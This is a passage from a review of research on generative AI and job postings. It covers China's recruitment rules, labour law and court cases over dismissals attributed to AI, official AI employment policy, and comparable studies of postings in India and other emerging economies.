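The most serious alternative explanation is the business cycle. Some of the largest declines were in sales-related work, where weak consumer demand would also reduce recruitment. Average exposure still fell when the researchers excluded property, construction, and information and software. Holding the mix of industries within each occupation fixed also left the estimated change within occupations almost the same. These checks make a slump in one of those industries a less likely explanation, but they do not rule out a general slowdown in which firms cut office recruitment first.

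### ShanghaiTech's estimate of missing advertisements

A July 2026 report by ShanghaiTech University goes further and estimates how many job advertisements AI has removed. It uses 743 million recruitment records up to April 2026. Its database has the same 116 million different descriptions, 1,267 occupations, 20,721 requirements and 44,479 tasks as the paper's, so it is not independent evidence.

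The two also appear to share an author. Yicai's *AI Restructures China's Labor Market But 'Job Disappearance' Is False Proposition* (2026) names the project's chief data scientist as Chen Qin, who is almost certainly the paper's first author, Qin Chen. Chen Qin had already written *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (2025) with Yang Yanqing, who directs the ShanghaiTech centre behind the report.

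The report compares each January–April period with September–December 2023. It estimates the slope between exposure and the change in an occupation's share of postings, then uses it to calculate how many postings exposed occupations lost relative to the least exposed tenth.

| Period | Slope, main platform | Slope, second platform | Estimated shortfall, main platform (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–April 2024 | −0.16 | −0.09 | 2.6 |
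| January–April 2025 | −3.39 | −1.44 | 30.1 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.24 | −0.92 | 16.9 |

Over the three periods, the shortfall is about 13.6 million advertisements, or 15.1% of the total. The report's explanation is that firms panicked in 2025, cut more jobs than AI could replace, and then recruited again, but postings do not record why firms cut jobs. The 2025 slope is also more than twice as steep on one platform as on the other, so part of the swing may be specific to the main platform.

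The starting date is a larger problem. Between early and late 2023, exposed occupations gained share, with a slope of +2.67, which the report attributes to a recovery in white-collar recruitment after the pandemic. The report starts its count after this recovery to avoid confusing it with the effect of AI. But if the recovery was a temporary surge, its end would look the same as a loss of jobs to AI. The same objection applies to the paper, which starts in the same months. A longer comparison would help, but the report has too little data for early 2022 to make one.

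The result also depends on the least exposed occupations, so a surge in advertisements for delivery riders would raise the estimated loss to AI. The report does warn that its figures are relative and do not measure lost employment.

The report's use of the exposure scores is harder to defend. It takes an average exposure of about 0.4 to mean that AI could take over about 40% of the work. Chen, Fang and colleagues caution that the score combines speeding up a task with taking it over and does not predict displacement. A task that AI makes twice as fast may still need a person throughout.

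The report finds that the declines associated with exposure were steepest among jobs that pay 5,000–8,000 yuan a month or require one to three years' experience. This broadly fits He and Li's finding that the cuts fell on jobs requiring little experience. Among jobs paying more than 12,000 yuan, the more exposed ones gained share, including those paying more than 50,000. The figure for that top band may be wrong because one platform recorded some yearly salaries as monthly, so Chen, Fang and colleagues leave it out of their pay comparisons.

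The two accounts also differ on how much people checked the data. The report's English summary in Yicai Global gives a correlation of 0.947 between the search patterns and manual annotation, but the later paper describes its checks on the patterns as comparisons between automated methods.

The report and the paper differ most on what changes first. According to the report, employers rewrite job descriptions before the mix of occupations changes, and Yicai adds that reorganised tasks produced about 21 million jobs, or 18.6% of the total. The paper finds that the adjustment came mainly from changes in the mix of occupations. It examines new combinations of tasks, such as software troubleshooting with administrative coordination, only in an appendix. The researchers warn there that phrases about coordination and reporting are among the most formulaic in job advertisements, so a new combination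 may reflect standard wording rather than a redesigned job.

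## Recruitment rules, state employers and labour law in China

In China, recruitment platforms decide which fields a job advertisement has, regulators forbid some requirements, and labour law makes it expensive to dismiss staff. A new rule can therefore change the content of job postings even when firms' needs stay the same. Labour law may also affect whether a firm that needs fewer people dismisses staff or stops recruiting, which would help to explain why AI-exposed jobs have lost share among postings. The strongest evidence is on employers' requests for men or women, because one study measured what happened when a platform removed them. Most of the other effects are plausible but are supported only by description or by inference from the rules.

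### What platforms let employers write

An employer opens an account on a commercial platform, posts an advertisement for each opening and screens applicants through the site. Rules on online recruitment that took effect in March 2021 list what the employer should supply, including the number of people sought, the conditions, the place of work and the basic pay. This may be one reason nearly all Chinese postings give a wage range. The same rules forbid discrimination by ethnicity, race, sex or religion.

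Many of the remaining requirements serve to screen applicants. Chen, Fang and colleagues sorted requirements into 16 classes, including conditions typical of China, such as licences, physical appearance, background checks and willingness to work shifts. They report that requirements rose from late 2023 as more employers asked for credentials. AI could have caused this, but so could a weak labour market in which employers can be selective.

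### Gender requests before and after a ban

*Gender Discrimination in Job Ads* (Kuhn and Shen, 2013) studied all the advertisements on one Chinese job board. Employers commonly specified a gender, asking for women as often as men, but did so much less often for skilled jobs. These requests were more closely related to the age, height and beauty the employer wanted than to skill level. Almost two thirds of the variation in requests was within firms, and a third was within the same occupation at the same firm, so firm fixed effects would leave most of it in the data.

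A regional job board later provided something close to an experiment. China introduced fines in 2016 for boards that carried gender requests, but enforcement was patchy, and XMRC, a private board in the coastal city of Xiamen, ignored the rule for almost three years. In late February 2019 it was ordered to comply. On 1 March it removed the "preferred gender" field from every advertisement at once, without telling employers or jobseekers.

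Kuhn and Shen (2021), in *What Happens When Employers Can No Longer Discriminate in Job Ads?*, followed 116,725 advertisements that attracted applicants both before and after that date. About 12% had asked for women, 12% for men, and the rest for neither. The advertisements received 3.1 million applications. Because the same advertisement was online with and without its gender label, they could compare each one with itself. They estimated the jump on 1 March, allowing for the season, the age of the advertisement and lasting differences between advertisements.

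| Jobs that had asked for | Outcome | Share before (%) | Estimated rise (points) | Relative rise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women's share of applications | 5.6 | 4.0 | 72 |
| Men | Women's share of callbacks | 4.8 | 3.0 | 62 |
| Women | Men's share of applications | 10.0 | 13.4 | 133 |
| Women | Men's share of callbacks | 6.8 | 9.9 | 146 |

A callback here means the employer contacted the applicant. (The rise in women's callbacks is 61% in the published version of the paper, Kuhn and Shen 2023.) The change appeared in the first week and lasted at least six months. Nothing similar happened in the matching weeks of 2018, counted from Chinese New Year, so the season is unlikely to explain it.

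The labels had worked mainly by putting people off applying. Even before the ban, women who applied for "men's" jobs got callbacks at 87% of the men's rate. That fell to 73% afterwards, but so many more women applied that their share of callbacks still rose. Men who applied for "women's" jobs went from 65% of the women's rate to 69%. Kuhn and Shen (2019), in *Gender-Targeted Job Ads*, had already argued that policies aimed at where people apply may matter at least as much as those aimed at how employers choose.

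The effect was smaller in the most segregated lines of work. Men had received an average of 88% of earlier callbacks in the lines of work where jobs had asked for men, but 68% in those of the jobs women moved into. Drivers, electricians and nurses were hardly affected. The study follows applications only as far as the callback, so it does not show who got the jobs, and the researchers could observe callback outcomes for only 62% of applications.

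About a quarter of these advertisements lost a requirement overnight, although no employer's preferences had changed. Skill counts such as those of Chen, Sun and Yuan should be mostly unaffected, since a request for a woman is not an ESCO skill. A broader count of requirements would fall, especially in low-skilled jobs, where such requests are common. Year fixed effects would not remove this change, because its size differs between jobs.

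### Age limits, licences and college majors

Employers on the Xiamen board asked for an average age of just under 30. China's Employment Promotion Law prohibits employers from discriminating by ethnicity, race, sex or religion, but does not name age. In its employment plan for 2026–2030, the State Council promises to curb discrimination and unreasonable restrictions on equal employment. If platforms respond by removing age limits, the number of requirements will drop again for reasons unrelated to AI.

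Some licences are compulsory, so a hospital cannot replace a nurse with an unlicensed assistant, however good its software. Employers can choose whether to ask for other certificates, but the state influences these too. It abolished the basic accounting licence in 2017, and employers may now be using the junior accountant certificate, which appears in many low-paid postings, in its place. The government is also creating occupational standards and skill certificates for AI work, and employers may start to name them in advertisements for jobs that have not changed.

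Employers often filter applicants by college major. Chen, Fang and colleagues found that 28.3% of postings name a major that they could match to an official one. Employers rarely use the official names, writing "IT preferred" or "studied nursing" instead. So the researchers gave a language model the Ministry of Education's catalogues and had it list the full names, abbreviations, colloquial terms and common misspellings employers might use for each major. They searched for these terms only in the part of the advertisement where majors appear, and tried the longest first so that "computer science and technology" would not count only as "computer".

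Vocational colleges have their own catalogue. At about 15, Chinese teenagers take an exam that sends them towards an academic or a vocational school, and vocational students then train for a fairly narrow line of work. If employers select by major, people whose line of work shrinks will struggle to move to another, and firms that need new skills will have to look to new graduates. This is plausible and fits the high rate of mismatched applications that Zhang and Li found on Zhaopin. But a posting shows only that the employer named a major, not whether it turned away good applicants who had studied something else.

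Colleges also respond slowly. A student who starts a three-year vocational course in AI in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2029, and the technology will have changed by then.

### Campus recruitment

Large employers recruit students mainly in the autumn and spring before their summer graduation. The Ministry of Education expected about 12.7 million graduates in 2026, which Huanqiu describes as the largest class so far. Competition for the best AI students now starts much earlier. *AI talent demand surges as top algorithm roles earn 27,000 yuan* (Du, 2026) reports that DeepSeek began recruiting the class of 2027 in late June 2026 and Huawei in July, about a year before those students graduate.

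Many other graduates are struggling. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 who were not students was 15.6% in May 2026, up from 14.9% a year earlier, according to *AI skills required for 4 out of 10 graduate jobs in China* (Ma, 2026). The labour ministry responded with an online recruitment month, in which more than 5,000 firms posted 200,000 vacancies for graduates, fewer than two for every 100 members of the class. Some firms may have posted vacancies only to support the campaign, which is another way official pressure could affect the data.

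Ma also reports that nearly four in ten graduate postings on the platform Maimai were AI-related in the first five months of 2026, up from nearly three in ten a year earlier. Maimai's AI counts have risen implausibly fast before, so the upward trend is more believable than the exact shares.

Few employers expect AI to reduce graduate recruitment. Du describes a 51job survey of 6,352 companies in which 7.3% expected AI to replace basic jobs and graduate hiring to decline, while 68.3% expected stable demand with some change in the kinds of job. The survey was part of a report on recruiting AI talent, so it may have attracted firms that were expanding. The 7.3% could also account for a much larger share of graduate jobs if they are large companies.

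Seasonal hiring also complicates comparisons over time. Kuhn and Shen describe a spike in recruitment after Chinese New Year, when millions of workers return from their home villages. Chen, Fang and colleagues and the related ShanghaiTech report both compare the last months of an earlier year with January–April. If factories and restaurants recruit most heavily in spring and campus recruiters in autumn, office jobs' share of recruitment will fall between those periods every year.

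This bias is probably small. ShanghaiTech's first comparison, between late 2023 and January–April 2024, has the same seasonal mismatch but shows only a slight decline in exposed jobs. Seasonal differences could explain most of the later decline only if something else had increased exposed jobs in early 2024.

### Household registration, agencies and gig work

Hukou, or household registration, ties each person to a home area, usually the place of birth, and affects access to schools and other public services elsewhere. Kuhn and Shen note that people looking for skilled private-sector jobs in large cities are much more likely than the cities' existing workers to lack a local hukou. Some job advertisements require one, which narrows the pool of applicants. Certain employers in Beijing and Shanghai can help recruits get a local hukou. This may allow them to offer lower pay, in which case the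 advertised wage would understate what the job is worth.

Hukou could also hide some of AI's effects. If a migrant loses an office job in Shenzhen, goes home and finds informal work, neither job will necessarily appear on a recruitment platform. The studies of AI and job postings discussed so far don't measure this.

Agency work affects the data more directly. Under the Labour Contract Law, a firm may use agency staff only for temporary, auxiliary or substitute jobs, and rules from 2014 limit them to 10% of its workforce. Advertisements for these jobs usually carry the agency's name. Chen, Sun and Yuan matched postings by employer name, so if a listed bank switched from employing its own call-centre staff to using agency staff, its demand for call-centre skills would appear to vanish from their data, even though the same people might still be doing the work.

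Most couriers and drivers who work through apps have no employment contract with the platform, so they have little protection against dismissal. The government has been adding some protections. For example, Jilin province began a pilot in July 2026 that covers work injuries for people on 25 platforms in passenger transport, delivery and local freight.

### State-owned firms

The state owns many of China's largest listed companies, and officials want them both to adopt AI and to provide jobs. The agency that supervises centrally owned firms joined MIIT and six other government bodies in issuing the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), which promotes AI in factories. In an April 2023 notice, the State Council told state-owned firms to maintain and expand recruitment, and allowed those that hired more graduates a one-off increase in their wage bill.

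That notice was issued midway through the period after ChatGPT's release in which He and Li find that private firms cut routine jobs and state-owned firms did not. State firms may have kept recruiting because they adjust slowly to new technology, as He and Li suggest, or because the government had just told them to and authorised the spending.

The sample covers employers of all kinds, so it does not show whether state-controlled listed companies respond to AI differently from private ones. Researchers could separate the two groups fairly easily, because company databases record who controls each listed firm. Incomplete coverage of job postings would be a harder problem. In Xiamen, public-sector recruitment runs through separate channels, and if state-owned companies elsewhere also advertise on their own sites, a fall in their postings on commercial platforms could simply mean that the postings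 had moved.

### The law on dismissal

The Labour Contract Law lets an employer dismiss a worker who has done nothing wrong only on certain grounds. Article 40 covers workers who cannot resume work after an illness and those who are still incompetent after training or a transfer. It also applies if a major change in the "objective circumstances" behind a contract makes it impossible to carry out and the two sides cannot agree on a new one. The employer must give 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay.

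Article 41 covers redundancies of at least 20 people or 10% of the staff. The employer must consult the union or the whole workforce and report to the labour authorities. Major technological innovation is one of the permitted reasons, but only if the employer still needs to cut jobs after it has tried changing people's contracts. As Beijing News (2026) points out, introducing AI is not by itself a legal reason to dismiss anyone.

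Lawful dismissal on these grounds costs roughly one month's pay for each year of service, and unlawful dismissal costs twice as much. For someone who has earned 10,000 yuan a month for ten years, that is 100,000 or 200,000 yuan. Employers owe no compensation for leaving a vacancy unfilled.

### Workers replaced by AI

Zhang Ying's (2026) commentary for *Internet Law Review*, *人工智能就业风险审查* ("Reviewing AI's risks to employment"), describes three decisions on whether AI counts as a change in objective circumstances.

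| Decision | Worker | What the employer did |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou Intermediate Court | Supervisor checking the quality of an AI model's output, on 25,000 yuan a month | Cited a technical upgrade, offered an ordinary operations job at 15,000 yuan, then dismissed the worker; said only at arbitration that AI could do the work |
| Guangzhou Intermediate Court | Graphic designer | Introduced AI drawing software and abolished the post |
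| Beijing labour arbitration | Collector of map data | Automated the work and abolished the department |

The workers won all three cases, mainly because the employers had chosen to adopt AI. An objective change has to be something the firm could not foresee or control, such as a natural disaster, so a business decision does not qualify.

In the Guangzhou case, the employer had also created a new post of "all-round designer", according to 长沙政法频道's *公司以AI取代为由裁员被判补赔3.5万* (2026) ("Firm that cited AI in dismissal must pay a further 35,000 yuan"). The court took this as a sign that the firm still needed designers. The firm had offered the dismissed designer no training in the new software and had discussed only severance.

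Zhang Ying draws three tests from the decisions. The employer should show that the job has really gone for good, that it tried retraining and transfers, and that the alternative it offered was reasonable. The alternative in the Hangzhou case, which came with a 40% pay cut, evidently failed the third test.

新闻日日睇's *杭州某公司以AI为由裁员被判赔26万* (2026) ("Hangzhou firm that cited AI in dismissal must pay 260,000 yuan") reports that the Hangzhou award was 261,695 yuan. The award equals about ten months of the supervisor's old pay and followed a dispute that had lasted more than a year. Zhang Ying adds that the supervisor had not found a comparable job more than a year later.

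These decisions indicate how other courts may rule but are not binding on them, and the statute does not specify whether new technology is an objective change. *Surge in AI-related court cases fuels calls* (Phoebe Zhang, 2026) reports growing demand for clearer law, and the State Council said in May 2026 that it was working on comprehensive AI legislation. *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) notes that workers remain vulnerable because the country's top leaders are pushing AI adoption while the economy is sluggish.

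The protection is also easy to avoid. A firm can cite poor performance, a reorganisation or a fall in business, and the court will then look mostly at whether it followed the right procedure. Zhang Ying gives the example of a team of ten whose work three people can do with AI. The role still exists, so the firm can dismiss the other seven one at a time without any single dismissal looking like replacement by AI. An employer that openly gives AI as its reason is more likely to lose in court than one that hides it.

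Other workers never go to a tribunal. Beijing News describes Guo, a subtitle translator in Guangdong whose employer gave all its translation and checking to AI. Guo negotiated a month to look for another job while still working. A customer service agent at the online retailer JD.com stayed on as an AI trainer, using ten years' experience of customers' questions to correct the chatbot's answers.

### Why the change may fall on recruitment

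If dismissal is expensive and recruitment is not, a firm that needs fewer people will tend to wait for staff to leave and not replace them all. Suppose an insurer has 100 claims clerks, of whom a fifth leave each year, so it normally advertises 20 jobs. AI then allows 90 clerks to do the work:

| | Clerks needed | Clerks who leave | Jobs advertised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year before AI | 100 | 20 | 20 |
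| Year of the change | 90 | 20 | 10 |
| Year after | 90 | 18 | 18 |

The insurer reduces its number of clerks by 10% without dismissing anyone, but its job advertisements fall by half. Dismissing ten clerks, each with five years' service and monthly pay of 8,000 yuan, would have cost it 400,000 yuan, or 800,000 if a court found the dismissals unlawful.

A modest fall in employment can therefore produce a dramatic fall in postings, which can also be temporary. The ShanghaiTech report attributed the dip and partial recovery in postings for exposed occupations to panic, but in the example, advertisements drop and mostly recover without the insurer panicking or changing its mind.

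People looking for their first job lose most from this kind of adjustment, because they depend on vacancies and have no contract to protect them. Firms may also hesitate to hire a beginner they might not need in three years and could not dismiss cheaply.

Some evidence is consistent with firms changing recruitment before they dismiss staff. The cuts that He and Li found were concentrated in jobs for people with little experience. Bao Chunlei, a researcher at a state labour institute, told Beijing News that AI mostly replaces particular tasks, and that firms may adjust by freezing recruitment or creating fewer posts. Chen, Fang and colleagues also mention the cost of dismissal as a reason to expect recruitment to change first, but they say they do not test this.

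Zhang Dandan describes firms in several countries that stop recruiting before they dismiss anyone. If this also happens where employment protection is weak, Chinese law cannot be the whole explanation. Training costs and staff morale, which matter everywhere, may also contribute. A good test would compare similar firms with different dismissal costs, such as those with many long-serving staff and those with few. If the law matters, AI should reduce recruitment more at firms with many long-serving staff.

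### Promoting AI while protecting jobs

The State Council (2025), in its "AI+" opinions, encourages AI adoption by companies in virtually every industry until 2035. The Chinese text sets a target of more than 70% use of smart devices, AI agents and similar applications by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. On 21 October 2026 the general offices of the Communist Party and the State Council called for the full implementation of the policy, according to a headline in *National Business Daily*.

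Two days later the State Council's General Office released guidelines with a different emphasis. Under the 18-point official text, dated 16 October, AI should go first to dangerous jobs and those that are short of workers. In labour-intensive industries, local governments should "exercise prudence over the scope, intensity and pace of AI deployment", as translated by Farquharson (2026) in *China's AI Jobs Problem*. Farquharson considers it new for so senior a body to call so clearly for slower adoption, though the policy as a whole still strongly favours AI.

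The guidelines also encourage firms to try out an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them change jobs. *Economic Daily* (2026) reports that the term had not appeared in a national policy document before. Officials reviewing AI projects in areas with controlled market access are to assess the risk to employment if it could be large.

None of this is binding on firms. Zhang Ying points out that the guidelines set no penalties and do not define what counts as a large effect on employment. They also do not specify the length of the buffer period or the rate of pay during it. Some local governments have gone a little further. In September 2026, Jiangsu province said it would explore a minimum share of human labour in labour-intensive industries, but published no figure.

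For example, Tiantai, a county in Zhejiang, had assessed the employment effects of 13 major projects of various kinds by November 2025. It postponed one, a platform for managing electricity supply, partly because the project would create few local jobs. In doing so, the county applied a much stricter standard than the national guidelines require.

The guidelines' most cautious clause may protect the wrong people. Chen, Fang and colleagues found that exposure to language models is lowest among poorly paid production workers, and the decline in postings has been steepest in more exposed work, much of it in offices. Robots may well threaten factory jobs later, but for now a translator or a junior analyst is more exposed than a sewing-machine operator and benefits less from a policy for labour-intensive industries. The buffer period also doesn't help people whom firms never hired. If it became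 compulsory, it would make dismissal even more expensive and give firms another reason to cut vacancies before dismissing staff.

In one of their less noticed points, the guidelines call for special surveys of how widely firms use AI, which jobs it creates or replaces, and how skill needs are changing. Data on actual use would fill the largest gap in the Chinese studies, provided the government lets independent researchers see them.

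Farquharson summarises broader doubts among Chinese economists. Almost all of those surveyed expect AI to do serious harm to employment in the near term. Many fear a vicious circle in which firms replace workers to save money, the workers spend less, and weaker demand pushes firms to replace more. They disagree about the long term and about gig work, which some see as a safety net and others as a slide into lower pay.

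Several economists doubt that the government has the money for its main remedies, retraining and wider social security. One warns that reforming social security could take ten to twenty years. Proposals include "skills accounts" that the state, employers and workers would pay into, and a "robot tax" on monopoly profits from AI. Many worry that the tax would discourage firms from modernising.

Retrained workers also need jobs to move into. JD.com plans to send 700,000 delivery and other manual workers to vocational colleges to learn how to maintain robots, but Zhang Ying estimates that there are about 10,000 such jobs. The AI jobs that state media recommend to displaced workers are often poor ones. In the 51job survey, AI data trainers earned a median of 8,977 yuan a month, less than a third of what engineers who build language models earned. Farquharson quotes complaints on social media about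 dull work and training certificates that employers do not value.

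## Evidence from India and other emerging economies

China's labour law and state-owned employers may have shaped the results so far, so other emerging economies may not follow the same path. India offers the best comparison because researchers have studied its job postings from before and after generative AI arrived. In both periods, demand weakened for office jobs that AI could affect, and after ChatGPT it weakened most for beginners, as in China. But the Indian postings come mostly from formal employers in cities, which account for a small share of the country's jobs. There is less evidence from Latin America, Southeast Asia and Africa, and much of it measures exposure to AI or individual use of it rather than hiring.

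### Indian recruitment before ChatGPT

Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues (2023), in *AI and Services-Led Growth*, used postings from 2010 to 2019 on India's largest jobs website. The company, which asked them not to name it, estimates that it carries about 60% of the country's online postings. It gave them a random 80% of its postings, and they kept about 15.5 million in services. Employers on the site must state a wage, information that many other collections of postings lack, as Copestake, Pople and Stapleton (2021) note in *AI, firms and wages*, the first version of the study.

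The researchers counted a posting as AI-related if it contained any term from a fixed list, such as "machine learning", "speech recognition" or "chatbot". These postings rose from 0.37% of the total in 2015 to 1.03% in 2019, and the 14 largest recruiters placed 31% of them. The researchers treat AI postings as a sign that a firm is adopting AI, which misses firms that buy it ready-made. They cite a 2019 McKinsey survey in which most companies had built their AI themselves, but that is much less likely to be true now.

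They then compared 2010–12 with 2017–19 for about 25,000 establishments, each defined as one firm in one city. They left out industries that produce AI, such as IT. Growing firms may recruit more AI staff and more of everyone else, so the researchers used each establishment's exposure to AI patents as an instrumental variable. They averaged this exposure over the jobs the establishment advertised in 2010–12. Because this job mix stays fixed, later changes in recruitment cannot affect the measure. When AI improved, an insurance office that had advertised mostly for actuaries had more reason to hire AI specialists than a hotel did.

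More exposed establishments did increase their AI postings faster. The researchers estimate that each extra 1% of growth in AI postings reduced the growth of other postings by 3.6 percentage points and the growth of their median offered wage by 2.6 points. The effect on postings varied by occupation:

| Occupational group | Effect on growth of non-AI postings (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Managers | −12.2 |
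| Professionals | −6.2 |
| Clerks | +1.1 |
| Personal, sales and security workers | +2.1 |
| Associate professionals | +5.1 |

Most of the fall in offered pay came from this change in the mix of jobs. When the researchers held the mix of occupational groups fixed, only the fall in the best-paid 1% of offers was statistically significant, and only at the 10% level. Chen, Fang and colleagues likewise found that shifts in the mix of occupations drove most of the recent change in China. The Indian postings also used fewer words for analysis and communication, such as "investigate", "predict" and "describe".

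The size of the main estimate is hard to believe. Going from no AI postings to one is a rise of 0.88 on the scale the researchers use. Multiplied by 3.6, this implies that a single AI posting would remove about 96% of a large establishment's other postings. Relating exposure directly to the outcome is safer. An establishment one standard deviation more exposed increased its AI postings by 1.9% more, which implies that its other postings grew about 7 percentage points less (1.93 × 3.6). The median establishment's growth was 24.9%.

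The larger figure arises because the method attributes the whole difference to AI recruitment. Some exposed firms probably bought AI software without advertising for a specialist. Others may have moved their advertisements for managers and engineers to rival websites, a change unrelated to AI. The timing supports AI as an explanation, since more and less exposed establishments began to diverge around 2016, when machine learning took off. In a separate comparison with similar firms that never advertised AI jobs, firms posted fewer other jobs in the year after their first AI posting, and fewer still over the next two years.

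Copestake, Marczinek and colleagues (2024) later presented estimates of −8.1 points for postings and −4 points for median offered pay. These estimates are for a 1% higher predicted probability of adopting AI at all, whereas the earlier ones were for 1% more growth in AI postings, so the new figures do not show that the effect has grown. The researchers stress that their results concern job advertisements rather than hires, and machine learning before generative AI. They found no effect on total recruitment or employment across Indian districts. New firms and the IT industry, both missing from the main comparison, may have offset the decline, or AI may still have been too rare to affect district totals.

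### South Asia after ChatGPT

The World Bank's *South Asia Development Update* (2025) used Lightcast data on 28 million online job postings from August 2020 to early 2025, nearly all of them from Indian cities. Employers sought AI skills in 2.9% of postings in January 2023 and 6.5% in March 2025. These jobs offered 28% more pay than others in the same occupation and city, or about 32% after converting the logarithmic estimate to a percentage.

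The Bank's economists measured the effect of ChatGPT with the same kind of regression as the Chinese studies, and added an index of complementarity. This index is high for occupations in which a person is likely to remain essential even if AI can help with the tasks. Teachers and lawyers score high on it, and call-centre agents score low. The table shows the change for a one-point increase in the exposure index, which runs from about 5 to 7 across occupations.

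| Complementarity of the occupation | Change in postings (%) | Change in advertised pay (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −28 | −13 |
| Second quarter | −32 | −12 |
| Third quarter | −20 | −1 (not significant) |
| Highest quarter | −13 (not significant) | −6 (not significant) |

The Bank summarises this as a fall of about 20% in monthly postings for the most exposed and least complementary office jobs. In one example, postings for call-centre agents fell by 24% relative to those for machine operators. The Bank concludes that complementarity protects workers. This is plausible but less certain than it sounds, because the difference in postings between the lowest and highest quarters of complementarity is not statistically significant, and a test across the full range is significant only at the 10% level.

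Beginners fared worst. Among jobs for beginners, those as exposed as software development grew 21% more slowly than those as exposed as an electrician's work, while senior jobs showed no change. This is close to He and Li's result for China. China abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December 2022, which could also explain the losses among beginners there. But India had no such reopening then, and people there could use ChatGPT from the start, so reopening is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

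Both countries could still have suffered from the end of the pandemic boom in technology hiring, which came at about the same time. The fall in South Asian postings began immediately, sooner than most firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot. Lightcast's coverage may also have changed. Postings in the least exposed occupations roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, and some of that growth probably came from new sources of job advertisements.

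Liao et al. and He and Li both found that advertised pay rose in exposed Chinese occupations, but in South Asia it fell by about 9% per point of exposure. The South Asian fall is surprising because losing junior vacancies should raise an occupation's average pay. However, only 16% of the South Asian postings state a salary, and the mix of employers that do so may have changed over time.

The effects were large in business services, which include the back-office and software work that Indian firms do for foreign clients. After ChatGPT's release, postings there grew 35% more slowly than others and advertised pay fell by 8%. Exports of technology services kept growing. A later World Bank presentation (2026) described this as a surge in exports with job losses for younger, upper-mid-skilled workers, but the postings show fewer openings, not dismissals.

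A survey of employers found milder effects. For *AI and jobs*, a case study that shares its title with the review discussed earlier, the Indian research institute ICRIER questioned 651 IT firms in ten cities between November 2025 and January 2026. Recruitment had slowed modestly, mainly at entry level. Demand grew most in the occupations most exposed to AI, which appears to contradict the World Bank's findings. Both could be right, because IT firms sell AI services and need engineers to build them, while the Bank's data cover every kind of employer. A survey also cannot include firms that have closed.

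Evidence on what Indian firms do with AI is weaker still. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) rates the reliability of each of its claims. It classifies its figures on AI inspection and demand forecasting in small factories as pilot results or vendor claims that nobody has independently audited.

### Exposure estimates for other regions

The World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026) estimates that 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are at risk of automation by generative AI, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. AI assistance could benefit 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 18.7% in high-income countries, according to the CADE Project's *World Bank says AI could accelerate development in emerging economies*. A joint study of 135 countries by the International Labour Organization and the World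 Bank warns that, because of poor digital access, developing countries may face disruption before they see productivity gains.

These figures describe AI's potential rather than firms' actual use of it. They also depend heavily on definitions. A year earlier, the World Bank used a different method and estimated that 7% of jobs were at risk in South Asia and 15% in other emerging economies.

Low wages are one reason an exposed job may not change. Suppose an AI tool costs $20 a month and saves a clerk ten hours. If the clerk earns $15 an hour, the employer saves $150 and will probably buy it. If the clerk earns $1.50 an hour, the tool costs more than it saves, yet both jobs have the same exposure score. The scores are also based on American descriptions of work, and a clerk without a computer cannot use the tool. Copestake, Pople and Stapleton found that even a score adapted to India did not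 predict which firms would advertise for AI skills.

Surveys of users give more direct evidence of adoption. *Generative AI and the transformation of Work in Latin America* (2025) reports a sample survey of generative AI at work in Brazil, and *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026) studies its use in small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria. Neither study uses job postings, so neither can show whether employers now ask for different skills.

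Some of the best firm-level evidence for Southeast Asia comes from one company's customer-support agents in the Philippines, the United States and elsewhere. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, whose research the World Bank cites, found that an AI assistant raised the agents' productivity by 14%, with nearly all the gain going to newer and less skilled workers. The evidence dates from 2020–21, before ChatGPT was released.

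The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* compares countries more directly and finds that ChatGPT displaced far fewer jobs in low- and middle-income countries than in high-income ones. It also finds that employment in developing countries has grown in the most exposed sectors, but sectors such as finance and IT might have grown anyway, so this does not show that AI created the jobs. Lower exposure explains only part of why developing countries lag in adopting AI, according to the report. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, cites a Bank estimate that one in five generative-AI postings is now in a middle-income economy, but that group includes both China and India, so the estimate may reveal little about Nigeria.

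### Informal work, office exports and access

Job postings give a limited picture of the labor market in any poor country because so much work is informal. In South Asia, 90% of workers have informal jobs. Only 17% of informal workers are in occupations exposed to AI, compared with 60% of formal workers, but they are so numerous that they hold about seven in ten exposed jobs. Few of those informal jobs will appear on recruitment platforms, so even a perfect study of Indian postings would miss most of the exposed workforce. The problem is probably at least as serious in much of Africa.

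When a country exports office services, foreign firms may make the decision to use AI. India's IT and outsourcing industry employs 5.4 million people and produces 7.5% of GDP, and the Philippines also relies on such work. If an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with a chatbot, job postings in the Philippines fall even though no Philippine firm has adopted AI. The World Bank finds that generative AI has affected jobs in South Asia most at globally connected firms. Brazilian offices mostly serve Brazilian customers, so their postings should depend more on whether Brazilian firms adopt AI.

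Just over 60% of South Asians used the internet in 2023, but only 36% of those in rural areas did. The share is lower in sub-Saharan Africa and higher in Latin America and East Asia. Small firms use AI less than large ones do, especially in more complex ways, and firms that have not adopted it mainly cite a lack of knowledge and high costs. Most South Asian firms are small and grow slowly. A study of large or listed employers will therefore overstate how much AI most workers encounter, and the overstatement is likely to be greater in India or Kenya than in China.

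### Why China is unusual

China is one of the few countries that develop advanced AI models, while most emerging economies buy or adapt models from elsewhere. Chen, Sun and Yuan could measure AI capability with patents because Chinese listed firms file many of them. India produces few AI patents, and most of its leading AI researchers move abroad, so the same measure would give nearly every Indian firm a score of zero, including those that use AI heavily.

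India's dependence on foreign technology makes it easier to identify cause and effect. Indian recruitment has little influence on which AI patents Americans file, so the patents are a largely external influence on Indian firms. *Toward Sustainable Workforce Development* matches Chinese jobs with Chinese AI patents, so the influence could run both ways. For example, a manufacturer short of inspectors may advertise for them and also patent a machine to replace them.

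China's scale is also hard to match. Chen, Fang and colleagues had enough postings to follow hundreds of occupations separately, whereas a study of Sri Lanka or Kenya would have to combine many occupations, which might hide changes in individual ones. China also has a huge domestic market for office work. Chinese results are therefore most likely to apply to formal office jobs in large cities elsewhere, especially in firms that serve domestic customers. They are a poor guide to farming, informal trade or the economy as a whole.

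### Chinese findings to test elsewhere

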